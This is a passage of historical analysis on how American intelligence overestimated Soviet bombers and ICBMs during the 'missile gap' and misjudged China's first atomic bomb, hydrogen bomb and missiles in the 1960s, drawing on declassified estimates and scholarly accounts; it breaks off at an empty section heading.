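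The Soviets may not have flown the same planes past the attachés twice. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who writes that the attachés reported formations of ten, nine and nine, 28 planes in all, and that the story of planes circling back is later speculation that nobody has confirmed. Some CIA analysts thought at the time that the Soviets might have flown every Bison they had. If so, the attachés counted correctly, but doubling their count was still a mistake.

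The forecasts that followed mattered more than the count. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) credited the Soviets with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a turboprop bomber with a longer range, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To reach 400 Bisons, the Soviets would have had to build almost nine a month for three and a half years. O'Daly's thesis *Living in the Shadow* (2016) reports that British intelligence later put actual output at two a month between January 1955 and October 1956. At that rate, the Soviets would have had about 120 Bisons by mid-1959.

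The high estimates of Bison production came from studying the factory. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts worked out the floor area of the Bison plant, at Fili in Moscow, from captured German aerial photographs. They assumed two shifts of workers and applied the "learning curve", the American aircraft makers' rule for how output rises as a workforce gains experience. Then they assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant. This method roughly estimates how many Bisons Soviet industry could have built if the government had wanted as many as possible.

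Analysts believed the Soviet Union would build a large bomber fleet because they had already assumed it wanted to be able to destroy the most important targets in the United States. American studies suggested that this would take about 500 intercontinental bombers. In March 1956, the intelligence agencies explained that they had relied partly on judgments of how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements". They also warned that they could not be confident of the numbers and that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead. The Soviets did roughly that, but hurried readers would have remembered the forecast of 700 bombers rather than the warnings.

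### The tail numbers

The best challenge to the forecast came from CIA economists under Edward Proctor, who knew a lot about the serial numbers on Soviet factory goods. The CIA had no charter to analyze Soviet forces, but it was allowed to estimate their cost, so Proctor's staff asked for the bomber data for that purpose. The Air Force had assumed that the Fili plant built Bisons in batches of ten. In the attachés' photographs, the economists found tail numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, so they concluded that the plant built them in batches of five.

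The Air Force objected that the sample was too small. But if the Soviets were building in batches of ten, each plane in the photographs had about an even chance of having a number that ended in 5 through 9. The chance of seeing just ten different planes without finding one such number would be about one in a thousand. The Soviets could have hidden the higher-numbered planes, but other markings showed when each plane was built, and those dates left no time to build the missing ones.

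Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, hesitated to overrule the Air Force on aircraft. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped the agencies bring their bomber forecasts close to reality by 1958. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. O'Daly notes that the first prototype had a range of only 5,500 miles, too short to reach the United States and return. In October 1963 the agencies counted 180 to 205 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers of both types, according to the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). That was less than a third of the number they had forecast for 1959.

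The correction came too late to affect the budget. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had asked for, mainly to build B-52s faster.

### Five hundred missiles

Kaplan argues that the bomber gap turned directly into the missile gap. When the forecast of 500 bombers collapsed, he writes, Air Force intelligence "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" and kept the number. CIA analysts went along because most of them had never doubted that the Soviets wanted a large force aimed at the United States.

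Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, gave a more charitable explanation in a November 1968 paper for the CIA's leadership, which survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He recalled that analysts had seen the Soviets cut back their bomber program and presumed that they were doing so in favor of missiles. This inference was sensible and right about the direction of Soviet policy, but it does not explain why the number was 500.

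The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers American analysts later concluded the Soviets had. Most of the figures come from a CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection. From 1960 the agencies counted missiles on launchers, because a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired at short notice.

| Forecast | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (SNIE 11-10-57) | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961, after up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 | none |
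| 1958 | 500 missiles possible in 1961 or 1962 | none |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 140–200 launchers | 350–450; Air Force 640 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | Army and Navy about 50; Air Force about 200; CIA in between | Army and Navy 200; CIA 400; Air Force 700 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | 50–100; Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300; Army and Navy 100–200; Air Force 550 |
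| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10–25 at the time of writing; Air Force about 50 | 75–125; Air Force about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **91** |

Accounts differ on when the earliest forecasts expected the Soviets to have 500 missiles. Stoertz gives a date between mid-1960 and mid-1961, as in the table, while Kaplan cites a November 1957 estimate of the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed. Either way, the forecast was many times too high. The agencies' last forecast, in September 1961, was very good, and its range for mid-1963 included the true figure.

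All four launchers of 1961 were at one site and held the Soviets' first ICBM, the type of rocket that had launched Sputnik. It worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and its super-cooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile that could be stored with its fuel on board. American analysts did not know this. They saw continued tests of a powerful, reliable rocket and assumed the Soviets meant to deploy it widely.

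### Too few tests

The slow pace of Soviet testing was the first sign that something was wrong with the forecast. By August 1958, American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president, thought the CIA was missing some. His source was Thomas Lanphier, a war hero who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM. CIA director Allen Dulles ordered a check, which found nothing to support Lanphier and suggested that his Air Force contacts might also be counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

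Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction between the count of Soviet missile tests and the forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs in the field by 1959 or 1960. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, and the count was only six. Lanphier thought the count was wrong, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the error was in the forecast.

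In August 1959, a panel of outside missile experts reached a similar view, concluding that the Soviet program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. In November 1958 the panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but the Soviets had carried out only 15. The agencies adopted the panel's view in their next estimates. Yet the panel still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

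### Proving that missiles were not there

A harder problem was that nobody could find any missile bases. In the spring of 1960, a working group of the intelligence agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a list that the Air Force had been reluctant to share. The group confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated four other sites as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, the CIA's head of missile research, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, who should have been easy to detect.

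The agencies drew different conclusions from this. The Air Force thought American intelligence was missing what was there, and officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, suggested that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. The Army's intelligence chief thought the lack of bases was itself evidence. In a dissent to the August 1960 estimate, printed in the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, he complained that his colleagues had set aside "negative indications" as insufficient and had therefore overestimated.

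How much the lack of bases should have counted depends on how much of the country the Americans had seen. Suppose the Soviets had $k$ bases scattered at random through the likely areas, and the cameras had covered a share $f$ of those areas. The chance of finding none is then

$$P = (1-f)^k$$

If the cameras had covered a fifth of the likely areas, the chance of missing all four of four bases would have been about 41 percent. Four bases would hold roughly the 35 launchers that the agencies expected in mid-1960, assuming eight launchers to a base, as the Soviets later arranged them. The 200 launchers at the top of the forecast for mid-1961 would have required 25 bases, and the chance of missing all of them would have been less than 1 in 200. These figures are only illustrative, because the real search was not random and camouflage or cloud could hide a base. Still, a base took well over a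 year to build, so many of the bases for 1961 should have been under construction in the spring of 1960, which made the Army's argument the stronger one.

More photographs were the obvious way to resolve the dispute, but Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. He allowed them again under pressure to settle the missile question. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and flights over the Soviet Union ended for good. One of Powers's main targets was Plesetsk, in the north, where the Soviets built their only operational base for their first ICBM. A successful flight might have settled much of the argument six months before the presidential election.

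Satellites took over from the U-2 that August. After more than a dozen failed attempts, the CIA's Corona program recovered film with more usable coverage of Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, and it took until the summer of 1961 to photograph enough of the areas likely to hold missiles. That spring, Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy had also told the CIA and the British, as their source in Soviet military intelligence, that the missile gap was a hoax.

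On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet long-range missile strength, according to the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had good coverage of just over half the areas where missile bases were likely, and allowed for a few bases in the rest. Only the Air Force dissented.

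### Boasts, budgets and votes

Khrushchev worked hard to make the Americans believe in his missiles. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized "the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". When his son asked him during this period why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles did not matter much, and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power," according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A CIA paper accepted the mass production claim as fact in June 1959. Blanket distrust had also failed in 1957, when a colonel held back a true warning about Sputnik.

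The American armed services had their own reasons to believe or disbelieve him. A large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and consistently gave the lowest estimates, so officials tended to discount the low numbers as well as the high ones. Navy intelligence was also less credible because its chief had doubted for years after 1949 that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. He had worked on the American bomb and could not believe that anyone else was clever enough to build one. The Navy's missile forecasts were closer to the truth than the CIA's, but perhaps partly because of these biases.

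Service interests explain why the Air Force's estimates stayed so high for so long, but not why the CIA, which would not have run any missiles, projected 400 launchers for mid-1963, when the Soviets had 91. Sherman Kent, the head of the agency's estimates office, tried to explain the CIA's position in a draft note for Congress in February 1961. He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. But because the missile was a grave threat, he did not feel they had "the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Military planners needed a figure, and once they had one, they could easily forget how weak the evidence for it was.

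By then, a study for Eisenhower had made the danger seem urgent. He had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither for a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but the committee went well beyond this. In November 1957, days after the launch of Sputnik II, it warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground as early as 1959. It called for 600 American ICBMs instead of the planned 80, and for fallout shelters across the country. Eisenhower kept the report secret, but newspapers soon published its main points.

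Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, made a subtler version of the same argument. They said that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than whether enough American bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back. As a precaution, they tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with as few as 150 missiles, far below the 500 in the estimates they had read. But after 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, and RAND got its figures from the Air Force. Most of its analysts did not know that other agencies were forecasting as few as 50 missiles, and even the lowest number they tested was too high.

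Democrats in Congress also relied largely on Air Force figures. Eisenhower was much less worried. In 1958 he had asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had assumed a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built, and Eisenhower was therefore skeptical of the new scare. He could not explain his calm in public without revealing the U-2, just as he could not after Sputnik. When Symington told him in August 1958 that the CIA was misleading him, Eisenhower could only reply that Symington's sources did not know everything.

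In January 1960 the administration tried to lower its estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier figures had described what the Soviets could theoretically build, and that the new ones described what they probably would build. This was an improvement, since critics had been comparing the most the Soviets could build with what the United States actually planned to build. But Gates's predecessor had said a year earlier that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, so the change looked like a trick to make the gap disappear in an election year. Senators questioned Dulles about the change at length on 29 January. He defended the new figures, which were still about 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961.

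That October John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". He won narrowly. In February 1961, weeks after he took office, his administration began telling reporters that there was no missile gap. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, before the Soviets did, and never had fewer ICBMs than they did during the supposed gap.

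Stoertz concluded in 1968 that the estimates had "contributed to" the scare but "did not cause it". He blamed the run of Soviet successes from the summer of 1957, which impressed both analysts and the public, and the habit of comparing Soviet capabilities with American plans. He pointed out that intelligence officers had neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates. Stoertz was defending his former office, but much of this is right. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts would have frightened Americans even if the CIA had given no numbers. However, if the estimate had been 10 to 25 launchers in early 1960, Eisenhower's officials could have contradicted Symington and Kennedy outright, whereas the actual secret figures partly supported the critics.

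### What the British did better

British analysts worked from much the same intelligence as the Americans, but their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. They had also expected fewer Soviet heavy bombers, 200 in mid-1957 and 400 in mid-1958, while the Americans expected 350 and 600. The British figures were still much too high, but by 1959 they were forecasting 200 for 1961, which was about right. O'Daly writes that the British suspected American "vested interests" of inflating the numbers.

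Freedom from those interests is only part of the explanation, because British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor for most of the period. These missiles could reach Britain, so British analysts had good reason to study them closely. In O'Daly's view, the British government cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 partly because of intelligence about the Soviet missile threat that later proved inaccurate. American and British analysts seem to have differed mainly in their assumptions about what the Soviets wanted, and both were slow to change their minds. The British assumptions happened to fit the Soviet ICBM program better.

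The Americans overestimated Soviet ICBMs but badly underestimated shorter-range missiles. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for these missiles in mid-1961, which was close, and expected the number to stay there until 1965. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, some of them for a newer missile with a longer range. Their 1960 forecast for 1963 therefore had four times too many ICBMs and less than half the right number of missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. Khrushchev did have missiles in mass production, but most could not reach the United States. American analysts had asked what the Soviets would need to destroy SAC, and had thought less about what they might want for a war in Europe.

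### Was it a reasonable precaution?

The Americans reacted to the missile gap by starting or speeding up about a dozen weapons programs at once. They also sent missiles to Europe to cover the years before their own ICBMs were ready (*Cover for Thor*). Thor missiles went to Britain and Jupiters to Italy and Turkey. Twigg and Scott (2000) call the Soviet ICBM program both the context and the pretext for sending the Jupiters. The Jupiters in Turkey became a bargaining chip in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them.

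The largest program was Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM kept in an underground silo. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 of these missiles. The missile gap helped start the program but can't explain its final size, because Kennedy's government kept building after it learned in September 1961 that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers. Air Force leaders had wanted several thousand Minutemen, so 1,000 was partly a political compromise. A president who had campaigned on the missile gap would also have found it awkward to stop much lower.

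People who wanted to prepare for the worst case had a serious argument. SAC's bombers stood in the open on a few dozen bases. In 1958 the agencies thought that 100 Soviet ICBMs could destroy almost all of them, and even on the CIA's lower figures of 1960 the Soviets would reach that point in late 1961. Forecasts that were too high would lead the United States to waste money, but forecasts that were too low might cause it to lose its ability to retaliate. American intelligence had been badly wrong about the Soviet bomb in 1949, so a planner in 1958 could reasonably refuse to rely on a low estimate. Soviet missile forces did later grow faster than Americans expected, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, though the American buildup may have been one reason.

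This is a good argument for protecting the bombers, but a much weaker one for matching the Soviets missile for missile. SAC spread its planes over more bases and kept some of them in the air. These measures were useful whether the Soviets had four missiles or 400, and SAC could relax them if the threat turned out to be small. Missiles in silos and on Polaris submarines were also much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Parking extra B-52s on the same bases did little to protect the force, and the Air Force rejected concrete shelters for the bombers as too expensive, at perhaps $10 billion. Kaplan suspects it simply preferred to spend the money on bombers and missiles.

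## What did American intelligence get right and wrong about China's bomb from 1964 to 1967?

The cameras that ended the missile gap also gave the Americans their first good look at China's nuclear program. From 1962, pilots from Taiwan flew U-2s over China on missions that the Americans planned. The Chinese historian Zhan Xin (2025), in *The United States used its air and space superiority*, counts more than 30 such flights by the end of 1965. Photographs from these flights and from satellites showed analysts most of the important sites. Analysts had much more trouble telling what was happening inside the buildings, so they relied on assumptions, above all that China's first bomb would use plutonium.

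### Expecting plutonium

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. Soviet engineers helped until relations broke down in 1959 and 1960. In December 1960 the American agencies guessed that China might start up a reactor in late 1961 and would most probably test a bomb in 1963. They strongly presumed that it would be a plutonium bomb, as *Whether to “Strangle the Baby in the Cradle”* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) explains. This was sensible, because the four existing nuclear powers had all started with plutonium and a simple bomb needs much less plutonium than uranium.

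The Soviet withdrawal was a reason to doubt that China's bomb would use plutonium. When the Soviets ended their aid, they had delivered none of the key components for China's plutonium complex, whereas the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the northwest, already had its main building. China was therefore better placed to enrich uranium than to make plutonium, but American analysts knew little about what the Soviets had supplied.

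Air Force intelligence expected China's first nuclear test sooner than the other agencies, whose estimates were vaguer. In February 1961 it thought a test "may occur in late 1961", according to a document published by Burr and Richelson (2001) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), a National Intelligence Estimate from April of that year, laid out the fastest schedule the other agencies could imagine. They assumed that China was making 30 tons of uranium metal a month, as they believed the Soviets had at a similar stage. That would fill a 200-ton reactor by September 1961. The reactor would reach full power in early 1962 and yield enough plutonium for a test a year later.

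Nobody had seen such a reactor, and the agencies thought China was unlikely to keep to this schedule. They expected the test to come after 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years". The Air Force dissented, saying China could test a bomb by 1963. The Navy's intelligence chief also dissented, arguing that nobody had enough evidence for any reliable estimate.

In December 1962 the CIA drafted another estimate, which again favored a date some years after 1963, while the Air Force predicted a test in 1963 or 1964. The agencies never finished the draft because they wanted to wait for more evidence. The Air Force was right, although its first forecast had been three years too early. It argued, reasonably, that a poor country can still build a bomb if its leaders concentrate their few good scientists on it.

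In 1963 the agencies got firmer evidence from new photographs, which showed what they took to be a small air-cooled reactor for making plutonium at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. They thought it could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and building a device would take another 9 to 12 months. They therefore estimated that China could test a device in early 1964 at the earliest, or in late 1964 or 1965 if it ran into normal difficulties.

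The test came in October 1964, so this was a good forecast, but the agencies were partly lucky. The day before they approved the forecast, the State Department's Richard Ewing called it "the most optimistic plausible view" and wrote that most of the agencies' representatives privately expected slower progress (memo published in Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). The reactor is also doubtful. Burr writes that Baotou had a small power reactor, but an earlier article he wrote with Richelson describes the site as a plant for nuclear fuel components and puts China's plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, much further west. In any case, the first bomb contained no plutonium from Baotou.

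### Not enough floor space at Lanzhou

The uranium for the bomb came from Lanzhou, which American cameras had photographed as early as September 1959. By the summer of 1963 analysts were confident that the 2,000-foot building there was a gaseous diffusion plant. CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) concluded that it could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and that 1968 or 1969 was more likely. The plant seemed to be short of electricity, since the dam that was to power it was unfinished and only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place. Analysts also thought the building could make only slightly enriched uranium for reactors, because weapon-grade uranium would require at least twice the floor area.

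According to Burr, Lanzhou was producing weapon-grade uranium by late 1963, only a few months after this estimate.

The argument about floor area had some basis in physics. Each time the uranium gas passes through a barrier, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 rises by a factor $\alpha$ of at most 1.0043. To raise the ratio from $R_0$ to $R_1$, a plant needs at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(R_1/R_0)}{\ln \alpha}$$

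passes, or stages. Going from natural uranium to 4 percent uranium-235, enough for many reactors, takes about 400 stages. Going to 90 percent takes about 1,700. Real plants need more stages in both cases, but the proportion is similar, so it seems natural that a bomb plant would need a much bigger building.

But most of the uranium-238 is gone by the later stages, so they handle far less gas and can use much smaller machines. By the time the uranium reaches 4 percent, a plant has done roughly three-quarters of the separating work needed to reach 90 percent. A building that could make reactor fuel in quantity could therefore, in principle, make a little bomb material without doubling in size. The analysts seem to have been comparing Lanzhou with Soviet plants, which supplied a large arsenal, when China needed only enough for one bomb.

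### A test site without a bomb

In August 1964, American analysts had to explain why China was finishing a nuclear test site when they calculated that it had no bomb to test. Satellites had first photographed the site, Lop Nur, in December 1961. New pictures from 6–9 August showed a 325-foot tower in the middle of a partly finished circle almost four miles across, with bunkers and places for instruments. The site could be ready in about two months.

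Meanwhile the analysts now thought the Baotou reactor had started later than they had previously estimated, in late 1963 or, more probably, early 1964. A device would take at least another 18 months, so if Baotou was the country's only source of fissile material, the earliest China could test was mid-1965.

In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, dated 26 August 1964, the agencies admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site with no device nearly ready. They suggested that Chinese programs often advanced unevenly, citing the supposedly unfinished plant at Lanzhou as one example, and that engineers would want to start early at such a remote site. They would not rule out a test in 1964 but concluded that "on balance" it would come later.

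This forecast was worse than the one of July 1963, although the agencies had better photographs. They let a weak argument about fissile material outweigh strong evidence from the test site. They had found only one reactor, but they had photographed only about half the places with suitable geography for one. They also dismissed the possibility that the Chinese already had enriched uranium.

Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, didn't know about the uranium either, but he took the tower as proof that a test was close, because nobody would otherwise go to the trouble of building one in the desert. In early September he also saw a CIA report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali that China would test a device in October. Whiting predicted a test on 1 October, China's national day, which was 15 days too early. This account comes from a much later interview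 with him, which Burr cites in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, but Burr's documents confirm that other officials noticed his confident analysis at the time.

In September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave a similar warning, telling an American diplomat "without hesitation" that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the weight of the evidence pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not found.

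John McCone, the CIA's director, wanted to send a U-2 over Lop Nur to find out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the test would happen sooner or later and that knowing the date was of little use. McCone answered that a firm date would help the Americans talk to Moscow, prepare their allies or leak the news on their own terms. President Johnson approved a flight in September, but by 8 October the CIA had told Taiwan that the flight was cancelled. Zhan gives several reasons, including better satellite pictures and the danger of losing a plane just before the presidential election.

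On 15 October a senior CIA scientist, Donald Chamberlain, gave up on the August estimate. The tower and its instruments were complete, and flights to the base, which had stopped in September 1963, had started again. According to Zhan, Chamberlain wrote that a test could come at any time, most probably within six to eight months, and China tested its bomb the next day.

### Uranium in the fallout

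China announced the test, so this time the Air Force did not have to prove that it had happened. But the Air Force's detection office, the successor to AFOAT-1, still had to determine what kind of bomb it was.

For three days officials continued to think the bomb had probably used plutonium. On 17 October McCone told the National Security Council that Lanzhou was unfinished and two to three years from operating. His *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964) explained the missing plutonium by a second suspected reactor, near Yumen in the northwest, which might have been running since 1962. Together with Baotou, it could make enough plutonium for six or seven crude bombs a year. On 19 October Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964).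 Later that day the analysis of the debris pointed to uranium-235. On 20 October Seaborg told the Cabinet that this finding came "to our surprise".

The design was impressive too. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, while the Chinese device used implosion, in which explosives squeeze the uranium from all sides. An implosion bomb is harder to design but needs less uranium, and Seaborg later called the Chinese device more sophisticated than the Hiroshima bomb.

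The analysts now had to explain where the uranium had come from. On 2 November the State Department's intelligence bureau had no satisfactory answer. It did not believe Lanzhou had been running long enough, knew of no other Chinese source, and found it hard to imagine the Soviets handing over weapon-grade uranium. On 24 November the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) correctly concluded that it had come from Lanzhou.

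The agencies as a group preferred a more complicated answer. CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), their estimate of 10 February, said that Lanzhou had probably enriched the uranium partway and that the Chinese had finished the job electromagnetically. In that process, which the Americans had used during the Second World War, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply.

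The theory let the agencies keep their judgment that the Lanzhou building was too small, but they had to abandon their 1963 judgment that it was "extremely unlikely" that China had developed any other way of enriching uranium in quantity. They now found it easier to believe that Chinese engineers had secretly mastered a second process than that they had made the first one work in a single building.

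### How the forecasts turned out

The table sets the main American forecasts against what happened.

| | April 1962 | July 1963 | February 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | After 1963, perhaps by several years | Early 1964 at the earliest; late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties | – | October 1964 |
| Weapon-grade uranium from Lanzhou | Not before 1965 | Not before 1966; more likely 1968–69 | Probably only partial enrichment so far | By late 1963 |
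| Medium-range missile with a nuclear warhead | Second half of the 1960s | Missile not before 1967; warhead three or four years after the first test | 1967 or 1968 | Autumn 1966 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Not in the 1960s | – | Not for several years, in deliverable form | June 1967 |
| ICBM | Ten or more years away | – | Little chance until after 1970 | 1981 |

The agencies were right that the Chinese would work on a medium-range missile of Soviet design, but expected it slightly later than it came. In October 1966, two years after its first nuclear test, China fired a Dong Feng-2 (DF-2) missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. In early November the CIA told officials it was unclear how far the Chinese were from a deployable weapon. China had begun deploying small numbers of DF-2s that autumn to threaten Japanese cities and American bases in Japan.

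American intelligence missed this deployment for years. In May 1968 State Department analysts wrote a paper explaining why China's missiles were late, but the missiles had not been delayed. Burr (2000), in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*, still praises parts of their reasoning, such as the point that Mao's Cultural Revolution was damaging research. Around 1970 the CIA could identify places where crews trained with the missile but no operational site. In 1972 the DIA concluded that China had apparently never intended to deploy the missile in 1966.

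Finding no missiles in China was much weaker evidence that none existed than it had been during the missile gap, because the DF-2, unlike the first Soviet ICBMs, could travel by road and its crews could hide it. American analysts had learned to distrust claims about missiles that nobody could see, and that habit misled them about China.

American intelligence most clearly underestimated China on the hydrogen bomb. On 17 June 1967 a Chinese bomber dropped one with a yield of about three megatons, 32 months after the first atomic test. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union more than six. The February 1965 estimate had said "several years", which is vague, but few readers would have taken it to mean 28 months. Seaborg had done slightly better in his October 1964 briefing. He thought a hydrogen bomb might take four or five years, but said the Chinese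 could manage it considerably sooner if they devoted most of their bomb material to it for political effect. The Air Force had done better still, saying in its 1962 dissent that China could test a heavy thermonuclear device before 1970, if only as a token.

By contrast, American intelligence came to expect Chinese ICBMs too early. The February 1965 forecast that China had little chance of an ICBM until after 1970 was literally correct. Two years later, *Peking May Have ICBMs in 1971*, by the State Department's George Denney (1967), reported that China might start test flights that year and have a few working missiles in 1971. Later forecasts moved the date further out. CIA's *Communist China's Strategic Missile Program and Communist China's Nuclear Program* assumed rocket tests would begin by the end of 1969 and called late 1972 conceivable and 1973 more likely. By 1974 the American command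 in the Pacific expected no full-range ICBM before 1977, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1974 CINCPAC China Assessment*. China's first ICBM became operational in 1981.

The 1967 forecast looks like an overcorrection. Five months after China fired a nuclear missile sooner than the agencies expected, Denney wrote that the forecast reflected the "rapid pace" of the Chinese program. But an ICBM is much harder to build than a medium-range missile. The agencies had said so in 1962, when they thought China would need ten years or more to build an ICBM.

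Some of the later delay was also hard to foresee. In CIA's *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974), the agencies judged that Chinese weapons programs had slowed since 1971, partly because Beijing was spending more on farming and basic industry, was on better terms with Washington, and could already retaliate against the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders had not yet made those choices in 1967.

In *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon*, Zhan (2007) judged that the analysts got the program broadly right but made two mistakes, about the material in the first bomb and about the hydrogen bomb. In a harsher 2025 article, he argues that the analysts' preconceptions led them to misjudge the test repeatedly, and that even the clearest photographs could not correct those preconceptions.

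The earlier verdict seems fairer to the estimates as a whole. The agencies knew where the main plants were and what kind of missile to expect. Their August 1964 estimate of the first test date was off by a few months, whereas in 1949 the CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet test was almost four years late. Zhan's later criticism fits the argument over plutonium, which the analysts gave up only after finding uranium on their filters.

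### Should the Americans attack first?

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said Kennedy used to think aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese nuclear plants, since there were only a couple of them.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants, and thought it best to act with Moscow. In June, as American negotiators prepared for test-ban talks there, Foster told Kennedy that the two powers together could handle the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". But Khrushchev refused to single China out. Officials then discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the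 son of Taiwan's leader, and the Pentagon began planning air attacks. Burr and Richelson's documents show that these efforts went beyond talk, although McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both Kennedy and Johnson, later said there had been no serious planning.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. In October 1963 he wrote that a nuclear China would be cautious and would not change the balance of power in Asia. *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964) applied this view to preventive war, arguing that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks" (quoted in Burr). An unprovoked attack would make the United States look like the main threat to peace in Asia, and Chinese propagandists could call it a racist effort to keep non-white countries weak.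 The Americans also did not know where all the plants were, so an attack might miss some. China would then go on building bombs, and the Americans would have to decide whether to attack again. Johnson would consider an attack only if China committed aggression first.

His point about intelligence was stronger than he could have known. When he finished the study in April 1964, the agencies believed Baotou was the urgent problem and Lanzhou was years from producing bomb material, but Lanzhou was already producing it. American bombers would probably have hit both sites, and losing Lanzhou would have set the Chinese back badly. But the bombers could not have destroyed uranium that had already left the plant, so China might still have tested a bomb within months of the attack.

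The study seems to have had an effect. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy that if Johnson was right, "there would be less incentive for us" to strike, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). On 15 September 1964 the president's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but left open acting with the Soviets. The coming election and Soviet indifference probably mattered as much as Johnson's arguments.

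Interest in an attack continued after the test. Chiang Kai-shek asked the Americans for the means to destroy the Chinese plants, and in December George Rathjens of Foster's agency argued that Johnson had undervalued an important benefit of an attack, that it might discourage other countries from building bombs. The more lasting response to the worry about other countries was diplomatic. Rusk had said in late 1963 that American interest in a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was "95%" because of China. The test prompted President Johnson to appoint a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, and in January 1965 it recommended a much stronger effort to get such a treaty.

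### Taking the drama out of the test

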